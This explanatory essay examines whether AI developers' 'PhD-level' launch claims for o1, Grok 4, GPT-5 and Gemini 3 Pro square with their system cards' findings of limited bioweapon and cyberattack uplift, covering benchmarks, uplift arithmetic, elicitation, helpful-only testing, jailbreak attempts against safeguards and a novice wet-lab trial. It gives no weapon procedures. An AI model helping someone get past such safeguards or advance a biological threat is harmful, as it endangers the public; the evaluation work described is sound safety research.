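# "PhD-level" AI marketing and safety reports of limited dangerous uplift: can both be true?

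## What do "PhD-level" and "no meaningful uplift" each claim?

When a company releases a new large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it normally publishes a launch announcement, which describes to customers what the model can do, and a *system card* or model card, which covers the model's capabilities, its risks and the developer's safety tests. Since 2024 the two have often seemed to conflict. Several developers have marketed models as PhD-level or expert-level in science while concluding in their safety reports that the same models would give an attacker little dangerous help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

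"PhD-level" and "no meaningful uplift" are both narrower claims than they sound, and whether they conflict depends on what the developer tested and on whom. They seem to conflict because a person with a doctorate in virology would surely be useful to someone trying to make a virus.

### The advertising claim

OpenAI made the phrase "PhD-level" familiar on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's technical post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), opens with the claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy on a benchmark of physics, biology, and chemistry problems". OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 beat them. Later in the post, OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at "some problems" that people with PhDs should be able to solve, not that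 it was more capable than them in every respect.

*Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024), a product post published the same day, made the more modest claim that the model "performs similarly to PhD students on challenging benchmark tasks". That claim described "the next model update", not o1-preview, the early version customers got that day.

The original claim was about accuracy on a set of exam questions, compared with a group of recruits, and it came with a warning. Eleven months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced GPT-5 without that warning as "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need" (quoted in Tangermann, *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*). This was a much bigger claim than the original, which covered only "some problems". xAI and Google used similar language to launch Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

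The exam behind the original claim is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark. Specialists in physics, chemistry and biology wrote its multiple-choice questions, and "Google-proof" means that capable non-specialists should mostly fail even with a search engine. The hardest part is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions. *All evaluations*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis' index of the tests it runs, gives Diamond scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Those percentages are usually reported for the full question set, so they are best read as approximate for Diamond alone. The people OpenAI recruited to take Diamond scored just under 70%, according to the *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe: scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 77.3% with one try per question.

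That average, the first famous "PhD-level" result, was due mostly to physics, where o1 scored 92.8%. It scored 64.7% in chemistry and 69.2% in biology. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had already scored 61.6% in biology, so the new reasoning method added fewer than eight percentage points in the subject that matters most for biological weapons, compared with about 33 in physics. The PhD recruits scored just under 70% overall, which puts o1 roughly level with them in biology and somewhat behind in chemistry, though the comparison is loose because the recruits' figure pools all three subjects.

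A high GPQA score shows that a model can pick the answer a specialist would pick to a short question with one right answer, even when that answer is hard to look up. The gap between 65% and 34% suggests that most educated people lack this ability outside their own field. But answering such questions is a small part of what someone with a doctorate does.

By 2026, the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on its *GPQA Diamond* page, updated on 1 September 2026. The model scored 95.45%, or nine wrong answers in 198, and two others are within a percentage point of it. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell models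 apart. If beating PhDs on GPQA were enough to make a model PhD-level, the leading models would exceed that level by more than 25 points.

Researchers anticipated this and built a harder exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The project offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. Contributors first had to test each question on the leading models at the time. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and only the questions the models failed, about 13,000, went on to human reviewers. On the finished exam, o1 scored 8.0%.

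So within a few months, o1 scored above PhD level on one expert exam and got more than nine in ten questions wrong on another. Neither score cleanly measures its level. o1 was one of the models Phan and colleagues used to filter the second exam's questions, so that exam consists largely of questions chosen because o1 and its contemporaries failed them. Other experts who checked samples of the questions also disagreed with the official answer about 15.4% of the time overall and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

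A year later, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. The paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports a score of 25.3% for GPT-5. That model dates from August 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The paper's account of what a high score would mean has aged better. A high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The organisers also barred open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. The second exclusion is sensible, but it means a model could score 100% without answering a single question about the subject of the safety reports.

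The best-known objection to "PhD-level" came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, who called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense at the All-In Summit in September 2025. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* quotes him more fully. He granted that current systems "have some capabilities that are PhD-level" but denied that they were generally capable, which for him would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". Tangermann reports that he also pointed out that chatbots could still make mistakes in high-school maths and simple counting if someone phrased the question a certain way.

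Hassabis was talking about a competitor, so his criticism should be discounted somewhat, but OpenAI made nearly the same point in its own 2024 caveat. He was also arguing about artificial general intelligence, which requires general ability, while a weapons threat may not. A system that fumbles arithmetic could still be dangerous if it had PhD-level skill at the steps where attackers get stuck. His objection refutes the claim that a system is "an expert in anything" but not the claim that it is "an expert in some things", and the danger depends on which things those are.

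### The safety claim

Each developer decides what to test for based on a safety policy it writes for itself. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. These policies center on the *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind at one time also had an *alert threshold*, a warning level below the capability threshold.

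The December 2024 update of the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. The card rated o1 low for cybersecurity. It rated o1 medium for chemical and biological threats because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said o1 did not enable non-experts to make such a threat, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

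"No meaningful uplift" is shorthand for findings like this, which developers word differently. For o1, OpenAI found that the model helped people who already knew a great deal, but judged that it would not enable a beginner to complete the task.

*Uplift* means the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with the same person without it. One can write that as a difference or as a ratio:

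- uplift as a difference = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)
- uplift as a ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success without it)

The comparison group works without the model but still has a *baseline*, usually ordinary internet access, because an attacker would have that anyway. A model that reproduces a textbook perfectly may add close to zero uplift if the textbook is online.

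Uplift can look large or small depending on whether it is calculated as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and a trained scientist's rises from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance has increased fivefold but by only 0.4 percentage points, while the scientist's is only 1.5 times as high but has increased by 20 points. Both calculations are correct, so someone could cite the ratio to call the novice's gain alarming or the difference to call it negligible.

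An uplift ratio is also limited by the highest possible score. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, noticed this in a trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran on Claude Opus 4. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and the trial's threshold for significant additional risk seemed to be a fivefold uplift, which would require a score of 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and no model could reach the threshold. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale may go higher, since Anthropic had not published its range. The 25% was also a score on an unpublished marking scheme in a text-based exercise. Uplift trials don't measure the chance of a successful attack, so every published uplift figure is a proxy for the quantity in the formulas.

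"Uplift" has more than one meaning. In the o1 system card, OpenAI wrote that o1 scored 59% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, "a meaningful uplift of 18% over GPT‑4o". There "uplift" means one model's lead over another on a test, not the help a model gives a person.

Most of the tests behind these verdicts are written questions, because they are cheap and a machine can mark them. In biology, a more realistic test is a trial in a *wet lab*, where people handle physical materials. Such a trial can detect *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions rarely convey in full. In cybersecurity, testers can give a model puzzles in which it must find a hidden string of text, or they can put it in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which it must carry out a whole attack.

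All of these results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. In its o1 launch post, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on a mathematics exam for strong high-school students with one attempt per problem. The same model reached 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Elicitation includes the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. It also includes getting past refusals, so developers often test a *helpful-only model*, a version trained not to refuse, to find out what the system could do without safeguards.

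OpenAI's testers tried custom training, prompting and tools to get the most out of o1. The company still told readers to treat the results as "a lower bound for potential risks", since someone with more time or a better harness might get more out of the model.

When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may make a *precautionary classification*, which means treating the model as above the threshold without having shown that it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Ho and Berg reviewed the safety reports of eight developers and thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, though they did not think the existing tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. A developer that makes a precautionary classification is therefore no longer claiming that the model provides no dangerous uplift, but it isn't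 admitting that the model does.

### Three sentences that cannot all be true

Put bluntly, the conflict looks like this:

- **(A)** The model has PhD-level scientific ability.
- **(B)** The model gives no meaningful uplift on threat tasks.
- **(C)** PhD-level help would give meaningful uplift on threat tasks.

If any two of these claims are true, the third must be false. A comes from advertisements and B from safety reports. Hardly anyone states C, because it seems too obvious, but assuming it is much of the reason A and B appear to contradict each other.

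Refusals can't account for a low rating of o1, because OpenAI rated the model both before and after adding safeguards, and the two sets of ratings were the same. Before the safeguards, o1 had not yet learned to refuse. If a report tested only the public version of a model, A, B and C could all be true in spirit, because the model might have the ability but refuse to use it for harm.

How much the three sentences conflict depends on how strongly one reads A. They barely conflicted for o1 in 2024, because a model can beat PhDs on some exam questions without enabling beginners to make a biological weapon. They conflict directly if A means "a PhD-level expert in anything", since "anything" presumably includes virology. The conflict grew partly because the models improved and partly because the unqualified version of the slogan prevailed.

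**The tasks differ, so C is false.** A model's expertise at answering questions may do little to help someone produce a weapon. A novice might, for example, text with a patient virologist who can explain everything but can't see the bench. How far the novice would get is an empirical question, and C assumes they would get far. Similarly, Ho and Berg argue that a poor benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous".

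If this explanation is right, exam scores should rise from one release to the next while novices in a wet lab improve much less, and getting better answers from the same model should not change that. People who already have laboratory skills should gain more than people who don't. If a lack of manual skill fully explains the gap, it should also be smaller for cyberattacks, or at least close sooner, because they happen on a computer, where a model can act for itself.

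Skilled people with web access scored about 34% on GPQA questions, which models now get almost entirely right. So in practice, models provide a good deal of information that a capable person with a search engine fails to find. This counts against one version of the argument, that a model adds nothing because all its information is on the internet, which the comparison group can also use.

**The testing was weak, so B is unreliable.** Suppose the launch team ran the model with maximum computing time, while the safety team gave it a basic harness and a few tries. Then A and B describe the same model at different strengths. If so, giving the model better tools and more attempts on the threat tasks, with no further training, should raise its score sharply towards what the advertising led people to expect. If a serious effort by capable outsiders changes the score by only a point or two, this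 explanation is doubtful for that model.

Weak *evidence* is a slightly different complaint from weak elicitation. Here the worry is that the tests can't support a conclusion either way, because the groups were small, the marking scheme is secret, or the exercise only faintly resembles the threat. B might still be true, but the developer hasn't shown it. If the evidence is weak, one would expect some repeat studies to find uplift and others not to, and developers to retreat from "no" to "cannot rule out" without any dramatic new result. Commercial motive matters here too. Ho and Berg note that developers arguably have an incentive to underreport or insufficiently test biological capabilities, since a worrying result brings extra safety work and friction, and they suggest putting more trust in outside testers.

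**The threshold is high, so B is true but weaker than it sounds.** "Meaningful" can mean "enough to trigger our policy", and a model may help quite a lot and still fall short of that. The sign of this is a system card that reports measured help in its body but offers reassurance in its summary. The model's classification would then change, with no new experiment, if the company moved the threshold or considered help to experts where its policy covers novices. o1 fits this fairly well. Six biology experts used it for a week on long questions about biological threats, and OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offers. The company still called the risk limited, because such people already have the expertise.

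**The advertising was exaggerated, so A is false.** People tend to suggest this explanation first, and it is the easiest to test without using dangerous tasks. If a model lacks PhD-level ability, it should fall short on harmless scientific work as well. A safety report that finds little uplift would then accurately describe a mediocre assistant, and better elicitation would not change the result much. But if the model matches PhDs on the harmless equivalent of a threat task and still gives attackers no help, exaggeration can't explain the lack of uplift.

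The o1 card, published three months after the launch posts, contains some evidence of this kind, and it is mixed. One test measured troubleshooting with 108 questions, each asking for a written fix to a serious error planted in a common published laboratory protocol. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model, including o1, scored lower. In another test, biologists with PhDs compared answers to long questions about biological threats. They judged the version of o1 without safeguards more accurate than an expert 75% of the time.

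## What did developers say about the same model at launch and in the safety report?

o1 was an early case of a PhD-level launch paired with a cautious safety report, and three well-known launches followed in 2025. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, and Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November. Each time, someone senior at the company compared the model to people with PhDs, and the company also published its own findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

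Those findings are in four documents. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) covers o1-preview, an early version of o1. The other three are xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

| Model and launch date | Claim at launch | Biology verdict | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | The next update "performs similarly to PhD students" on benchmark tasks | Medium: can help experts plan, does not enable non-experts | Low |
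| Grok 4, July 2025 | "Better than PhD level" on academic questions | "Expert-level" ability, but low overall risk with safeguards in place | Below a human professional at carrying out whole attacks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "A legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" | High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices | Below the High threshold |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | "PhD-level reasoning" | Below the capability threshold: accurate answers with too little novelty and detail | Above the alert threshold, below the capability threshold |

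The developers rate different things, so their verdicts can't be compared directly. xAI's "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, while OpenAI's "High" for GPT-5 describes the model's ability before safeguards are applied. Google reports whether its model reached a threshold Google defined.

### o1-preview: useful to experts, not to beginners

OpenAI published the launch posts and the safety card for o1-preview on the same day. The comparison with PhD students was about the next update, not the model the card covered, but this matters little in practice. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond with one try per question, four points below o1 and above the PhD recruits' score. When OpenAI rated the finished o1 three months later, it left the biology and cyber ratings unchanged.

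The model was rated medium in biology because it could help experts plan but would not give beginners the laboratory skills they lacked. OpenAI later gave the same reasoning for o1.

The tests behind that rating are better evidence of PhD-level biology than the launch posts. o1-preview scored only 65.9% on GPQA Diamond's biology questions. For the safety card, OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare models' answers to long questions about biological threats with one of the three highest-scoring answers from experts with internet access. The judges preferred the answers from the version of o1-preview without safeguards 72% of the time for accuracy and 74% of the time for ease of carrying out the procedure in a lab. They only read the procedures, so the 74% reflects their opinion of written instructions.

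OpenAI did not find that o1-preview was useless to an attacker. As with o1 later, six biology experts used it for a week, and all found it significantly useful. Two said it was significantly helpful for providing information they wouldn't have found online.

Other results were much weaker. The six experts reported that the model often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols. o1-preview without safeguards and its predecessor, GPT-4o, both scored 39.4% on 33 questions about planning molecular cloning, a routine way of copying and joining pieces of DNA. OpenAI also tested whether several models could use a computer to do a lab assistant's office work, such as ordering DNA, and concluded that they could not yet automate it.

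OpenAI had no hands-on trial with novices to support its conclusion that o1-preview couldn't help them. It was still developing wet-lab tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released the model. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, therefore questions what evidence OpenAI had for that conclusion (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

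Even so, the launch claim and the safety verdict are compatible, because OpenAI didn't have to play down the model's scientific knowledge to reach that verdict. Whether a lack of laboratory skills holds beginners back that much is a separate question.

### Grok 4: a safety card that agrees with the advertisement

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, claimed at the July 2025 launch that Grok 4 was "better than PhD level". He limited the claim to academic questions, so it was closer to OpenAI's original wording in 2024 than to Altman's "expert in anything" a month later. xAI released no model card with Grok 4, so for several weeks the public had no safety report to compare with Musk's claim.

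In the card, dated 20 August, xAI named Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as its area of highest concern and wrote that they significantly exceeded the human expert baselines. The company removed the model's safeguards before measuring these abilities, so the scores reflect what the model could do without them.

Two of the tests had an expert score for comparison. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol. The version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to software developers scored 47%, while experts averaged 38.4%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its best model on that test, o1-preview, scored 36%, so the leading models seem to have passed the expert average in the months between the two reports.

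The second test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. xAI used only the text questions and reported a score of 60%, against an expert baseline of 22.1%. It called its results on both tests superhuman.

"Superhuman" may be roughly right for VCT, but the 60% score is uncertain. The version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer app scored 71%, and the 11-point difference suggests that the set-up matters a lot. Grok 4 scored only 45.8% on the text questions when SecureBio tested it, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5. Refusals probably don't explain the lower score, since SecureBio saw few or none on tests of this kind.

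The test format might explain some of the difference between the scores. SecureBio had made the test harder by allowing a question to have several correct options, and xAI didn't say which version it used. The 22.1% expert baseline also seems to come from the full test, including images, so it is not exactly comparable to a text-only score. Still, SecureBio's lower figure is about twice that baseline.

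Despite results like these, xAI concluded that Grok 4 "overall presents a low risk", on the condition that its safeguards were in place. These included instructions for the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters that block questions about critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons. xAI reported that with the safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers tried standard tricks to get around the refusals.

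xAI therefore never claimed that the model's knowledge would be of little use to an attacker. It claimed that attackers wouldn't get at the knowledge. Elsewhere in the card it wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry to the creation of bioweapons", citing a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey. That is close to the opposite of "no meaningful uplift". xAI did add that a high score shows a greater ability to enable weapons development and not necessarily a greater risk, but this is a much smaller reservation than the ones OpenAI and Google made.

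The usual complaint, that the advertising claims more than the safety report does, therefore doesn't apply to Grok 4's biology results. It applies better to cyberattacks, where xAI reported that the model remained less capable than a human professional. In biology, the better complaints are that xAI published the model card late and that the low-risk verdict depends on filters continuing to work.

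### GPT-5: a high rating without a finding

Altman's phrase "legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" is the broadest of the four launch claims. The safety card came out on 7 August 2025 and covers a system of several models. Its conclusion about biology applies to gpt-5-thinking, the model that reasons at length about hard problems.

OpenAI treated that model as High in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It defined a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to. It said it chose the rating mainly to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable.

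This is a precautionary classification, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 three months earlier. OpenAI seems to have thought that the model probably hadn't reached the threshold but was close enough to warrant caution.

The written tests help explain why it was hard to be sure. SecureBio ran gpt-5-thinking ten times on each of its question sets. The model averaged 41.4% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.6% on questions matched to their own specialties. It also outscored the experts on questions about human pathogens (53.7% to 30.8%) and molecular biology (48.0% to 32.4%). On these question sets, Altman's claim holds up in the area where expert-level ability is most worrying.

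OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge gave a less flattering picture. One set of multiple-choice questions covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at each stage of making a biological threat. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI compared the models with two human scores:

- **63%**, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, meaning someone who did better than about four in five of the experts tested.
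- **80%**, the consensus score, which reflects the experts' combined answers.

Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two. One could fairly call that PhD-level, or even better than most PhDs, but beating the 63% mark was not new. In the 2024 card for o1-preview, OpenAI had reported 66.7% for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same set of questions, taking the most common of 32 answers to each.

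GPT-5 did worse when it had to write its own answer instead of choosing one. On the 108 protocol questions that OpenAI had also used for o1, every model still scored below both the median PhD scientist's 42% and the experts' consensus score of 54%. These questions covered ordinary laboratory work, not a specialized part of weapons development. OpenAI published the results on the same day it launched GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert in anything."

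SecureBio found similarly mixed results in longer tasks, using a helpful-only version of the model. That version far outperformed experienced people on a computer-based design task, but it scored 0.15 to people's 0.22 at programming a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA procedure. The public version refused every prompt in these tests, so testing it alone would not have revealed either result.

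GPT-5 also did not clearly improve on the model it replaced in virology. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, scored 42.0% on the full virology test, slightly above gpt-5-thinking, and remained the best model on the tacit-knowledge questions. SecureBio judged the two models broadly similar overall. When Altman announced GPT-5, he made far grander claims than OpenAI had made for o1, but there was no comparable jump in the abilities that matter for biological weapons.

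OpenAI concluded more straightforwardly that GPT-5 did not meet the High threshold in cyber. In biology, the launch claim and the system card conflict only in part. Altman claimed expertise in "anything", while the card reports expert scores on some tests, sub-expert scores on others, and no proof either way about whether the model helps novices. These results undermine Altman's claim, but they don't support a conclusion of "no meaningful uplift".

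### Gemini 3 Pro: PhD-level reasoning, minimal help

Google's claims are the hardest to reconcile. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai introduced Gemini 3 as Google's most intelligent model. In the same post, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "demonstrates PhD-level reasoning" and cited scores of 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam.

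Hassabis had called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense two months earlier. He can defend the wording, because he had also granted that current systems had some PhD-level capabilities, and "PhD-level reasoning" on two named exams could be one of them. But the announcement went further by also describing the model as highly capable of solving complex problems across science and mathematics "with a high degree of reliability".

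The safety report from the same month describes more limited scientific ability. Google found that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the model "generally fails to offer novel or sufficiently complete and detailed instructions" to make low-to-medium-resourced attackers significantly more capable. Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Two months earlier, it had revised the framework that contains these thresholds.

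Google based this verdict on several kinds of test. In one, the model answered open-ended questions about a range of threats, attackers and resources. Its answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that such attackers would need to act on them. In another, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. For each stage, they had a short summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone, and they tried to get something more useful from the model. Google reported minimal uplift in all four areas. In biology and chemistry, the model helped mostly by saving time on compiling public information.

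Outside testers reached a similar conclusion about chemistry and biology. They found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users, but was of minimal use to less trained users and sometimes made things worse for them. This resembles the split between experts and beginners that OpenAI described for o1-preview 14 months earlier, even though the top GPQA Diamond score had risen a great deal since then.

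The two companies gave different reasons for their verdicts, though. OpenAI had said that beginners lacked laboratory skills, which is a limitation of the user. Google's experts found fault with the model's answers, which lacked sufficient practical detail, step-by-step instructions or correct multi-step pathways. A person with a doctorate in the relevant field could presumably supply at least some of those. If a model reliably solves complex scientific problems, it is strange that it can't lay out a correct sequence of steps for a dangerous one.

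Perhaps the exams and the threat questions test different things. GPQA requires the model to pick one of several short answers, while a threat scenario requires a long plan in which every step has to work. Google's own multiple-choice results suggest that a general improvement in "reasoning" did not carry over equally even to written biology tests. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, and did notably better on its cloning problems than Google's previous best model. There was no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test.

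The report's evidence also has limits. Google ran the full set of threat tests on a similar earlier version of the model and only limited additional tests on the final one, having found no material change in capability between them. Experts judged that the model gave "minimal uplift" in the scenario exercise, which did not measure how often people succeeded with and without it. Google considered early results from a trial with novices in a real laboratory, but the participants had used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called the link between model tests and real-world risk an open question and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

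In cybersecurity, Google reported that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, a less reassuring result than in biology. The announcement didn't mention any of these results. In it, Google said that Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model, named some of the outside testers and referred readers to the model card. A customer who read only the announcement would not have learned that Google's experts had found the model's answers on weapons too thin to be of much use.

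### How strong is the contrast?

In SecureBio's results on text-only virology questions, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.0% and Grok 4 scored 45.8%, a gap much smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either model. Yet OpenAI rated its model High and xAI called its model low risk. The ratings differed because OpenAI was classifying the model before safeguards and xAI was judging the product after them, so comparing only the ratings would make GPT-5 seem much better at virology than Grok 4.

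Advertising and safety reporting therefore do differ, but how much depends on the model. They differ little on Grok 4's biology results, because xAI claimed expert-level ability in both. They differ partly for GPT-5, because OpenAI's tests contradict the claim of expertise in "anything", but the company did not say that the model gave novices no meaningful help. They differ only slightly for o1-preview, because the launch claim was about benchmark tasks and OpenAI said openly in the safety card that the model helped experts.

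Only Google made strong versions of both claims about the same model in the same month. The four launches are prominent ones, not a random sample, so they can't show how common the conflict is across the industry. But Gemini 3 Pro shows that the conflict isn't just a misreading of system cards. Google found the model's answers accurate and still judged that they would do little to help the attackers it had in mind.

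## Why might a model with expert answers give a novice little help in biology?

The most charitable explanation of Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is that a model can be excellent at science exams without being much help in making a weapon, because these are different tasks.

Difficult laboratory work takes at least four abilities: knowing facts, planning a sequence of steps, troubleshooting when a step fails, and physically carrying out the work. GPQA tests knowledge of facts, and the virology and protocol questions in the system cards test a written form of troubleshooting. A chatbot can help with the physical work only by telling someone what to do. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend measuring these abilities separately, because a gain in one may not carry over to another.

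Much of a model's ability can go unused in the lab when a novice doesn't know what to tell it. Exam questions are written by experts who have already noticed what matters and used the right technical terms. A beginner may not realize that a slight change in a dish since yesterday is worth mentioning.

Even when a novice asks a good question, the answer may not help if they can't tell whether it is right. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the design of a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An early set-up, which used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. An experienced scientist would ignore this advice, but a beginner might waste an hour looking for the button.

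Finally, the novice has to carry out the laboratory work. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require, and argues that people learn these from hands-on mentors. Correct written instructions may therefore be of little help with this part of the work.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. Three steps depend on knowledge and two on skilled hands. With only the internet, a novice gets each knowledge step right 85% of the time, and a model raises this to 95%. Each hands-on step succeeds 30% of the time either way. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the five chances multiplied together:

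- internet only: 0.85³ × 0.30² ≈ 5.5%
- with the model: 0.95³ × 0.30² ≈ 7.7%

The model has removed two-thirds of the novice's mistakes on the knowledge steps, but it has raised the chance of finishing by a factor of only 1.4, or about two percentage points. Even a model that was never wrong couldn't raise that chance above 9%, because the novice would still get through all the hands-on steps only 9% of the time. In this example, the model has expert knowledge but gives little uplift, which shows that expert help doesn't have to make a big difference.

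These numbers are invented, though, and the conclusion depends on them. If the internet got the novice through each knowledge step only half the time, the chance of finishing without the model would be 1.1%, and the model would increase it almost sevenfold. The conclusion also depends on the model being no help with the hands-on steps. If good coaching from the model raised the chance of success on each of those from 30% to 40%, the chance of finishing would be 13.7%, about two and a half times the original internet-only figure.

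The 9% ceiling also assumes that the novice gets only one try. With three independent tries at each hands-on step, the chance of finishing rises to about 27% without the model and 37% with it. The ratio is still 1.4, but the model now adds more than ten percentage points. An attacker with time and materials would be closer to the three-try case, so a small ratio is reassuring only if the baseline is also low.

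### Novices in a real laboratory

Early public trials mostly tested only planning. Chan and colleagues describe two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit compared with the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Walsh (2024) pointed out that these trials tested plans and access to information, and that no participant made anything. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models available at the time didn't meaningfully raise the risk, but also noted that researchers had no detailed account of how better information would lead to real harm.

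In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a wet lab. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

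The participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. They were given a list of goals and had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The tasks used safe materials but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks at the core of that process. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

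This is almost certainly the Panoplia trial that Google cited in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the study, used to be called Panoplia, and the trial's registration documents are still on Panoplia's website.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the results down by task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
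| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, or keeping cells alive, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 62.5%, which was significant. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so that result deserves some caution.

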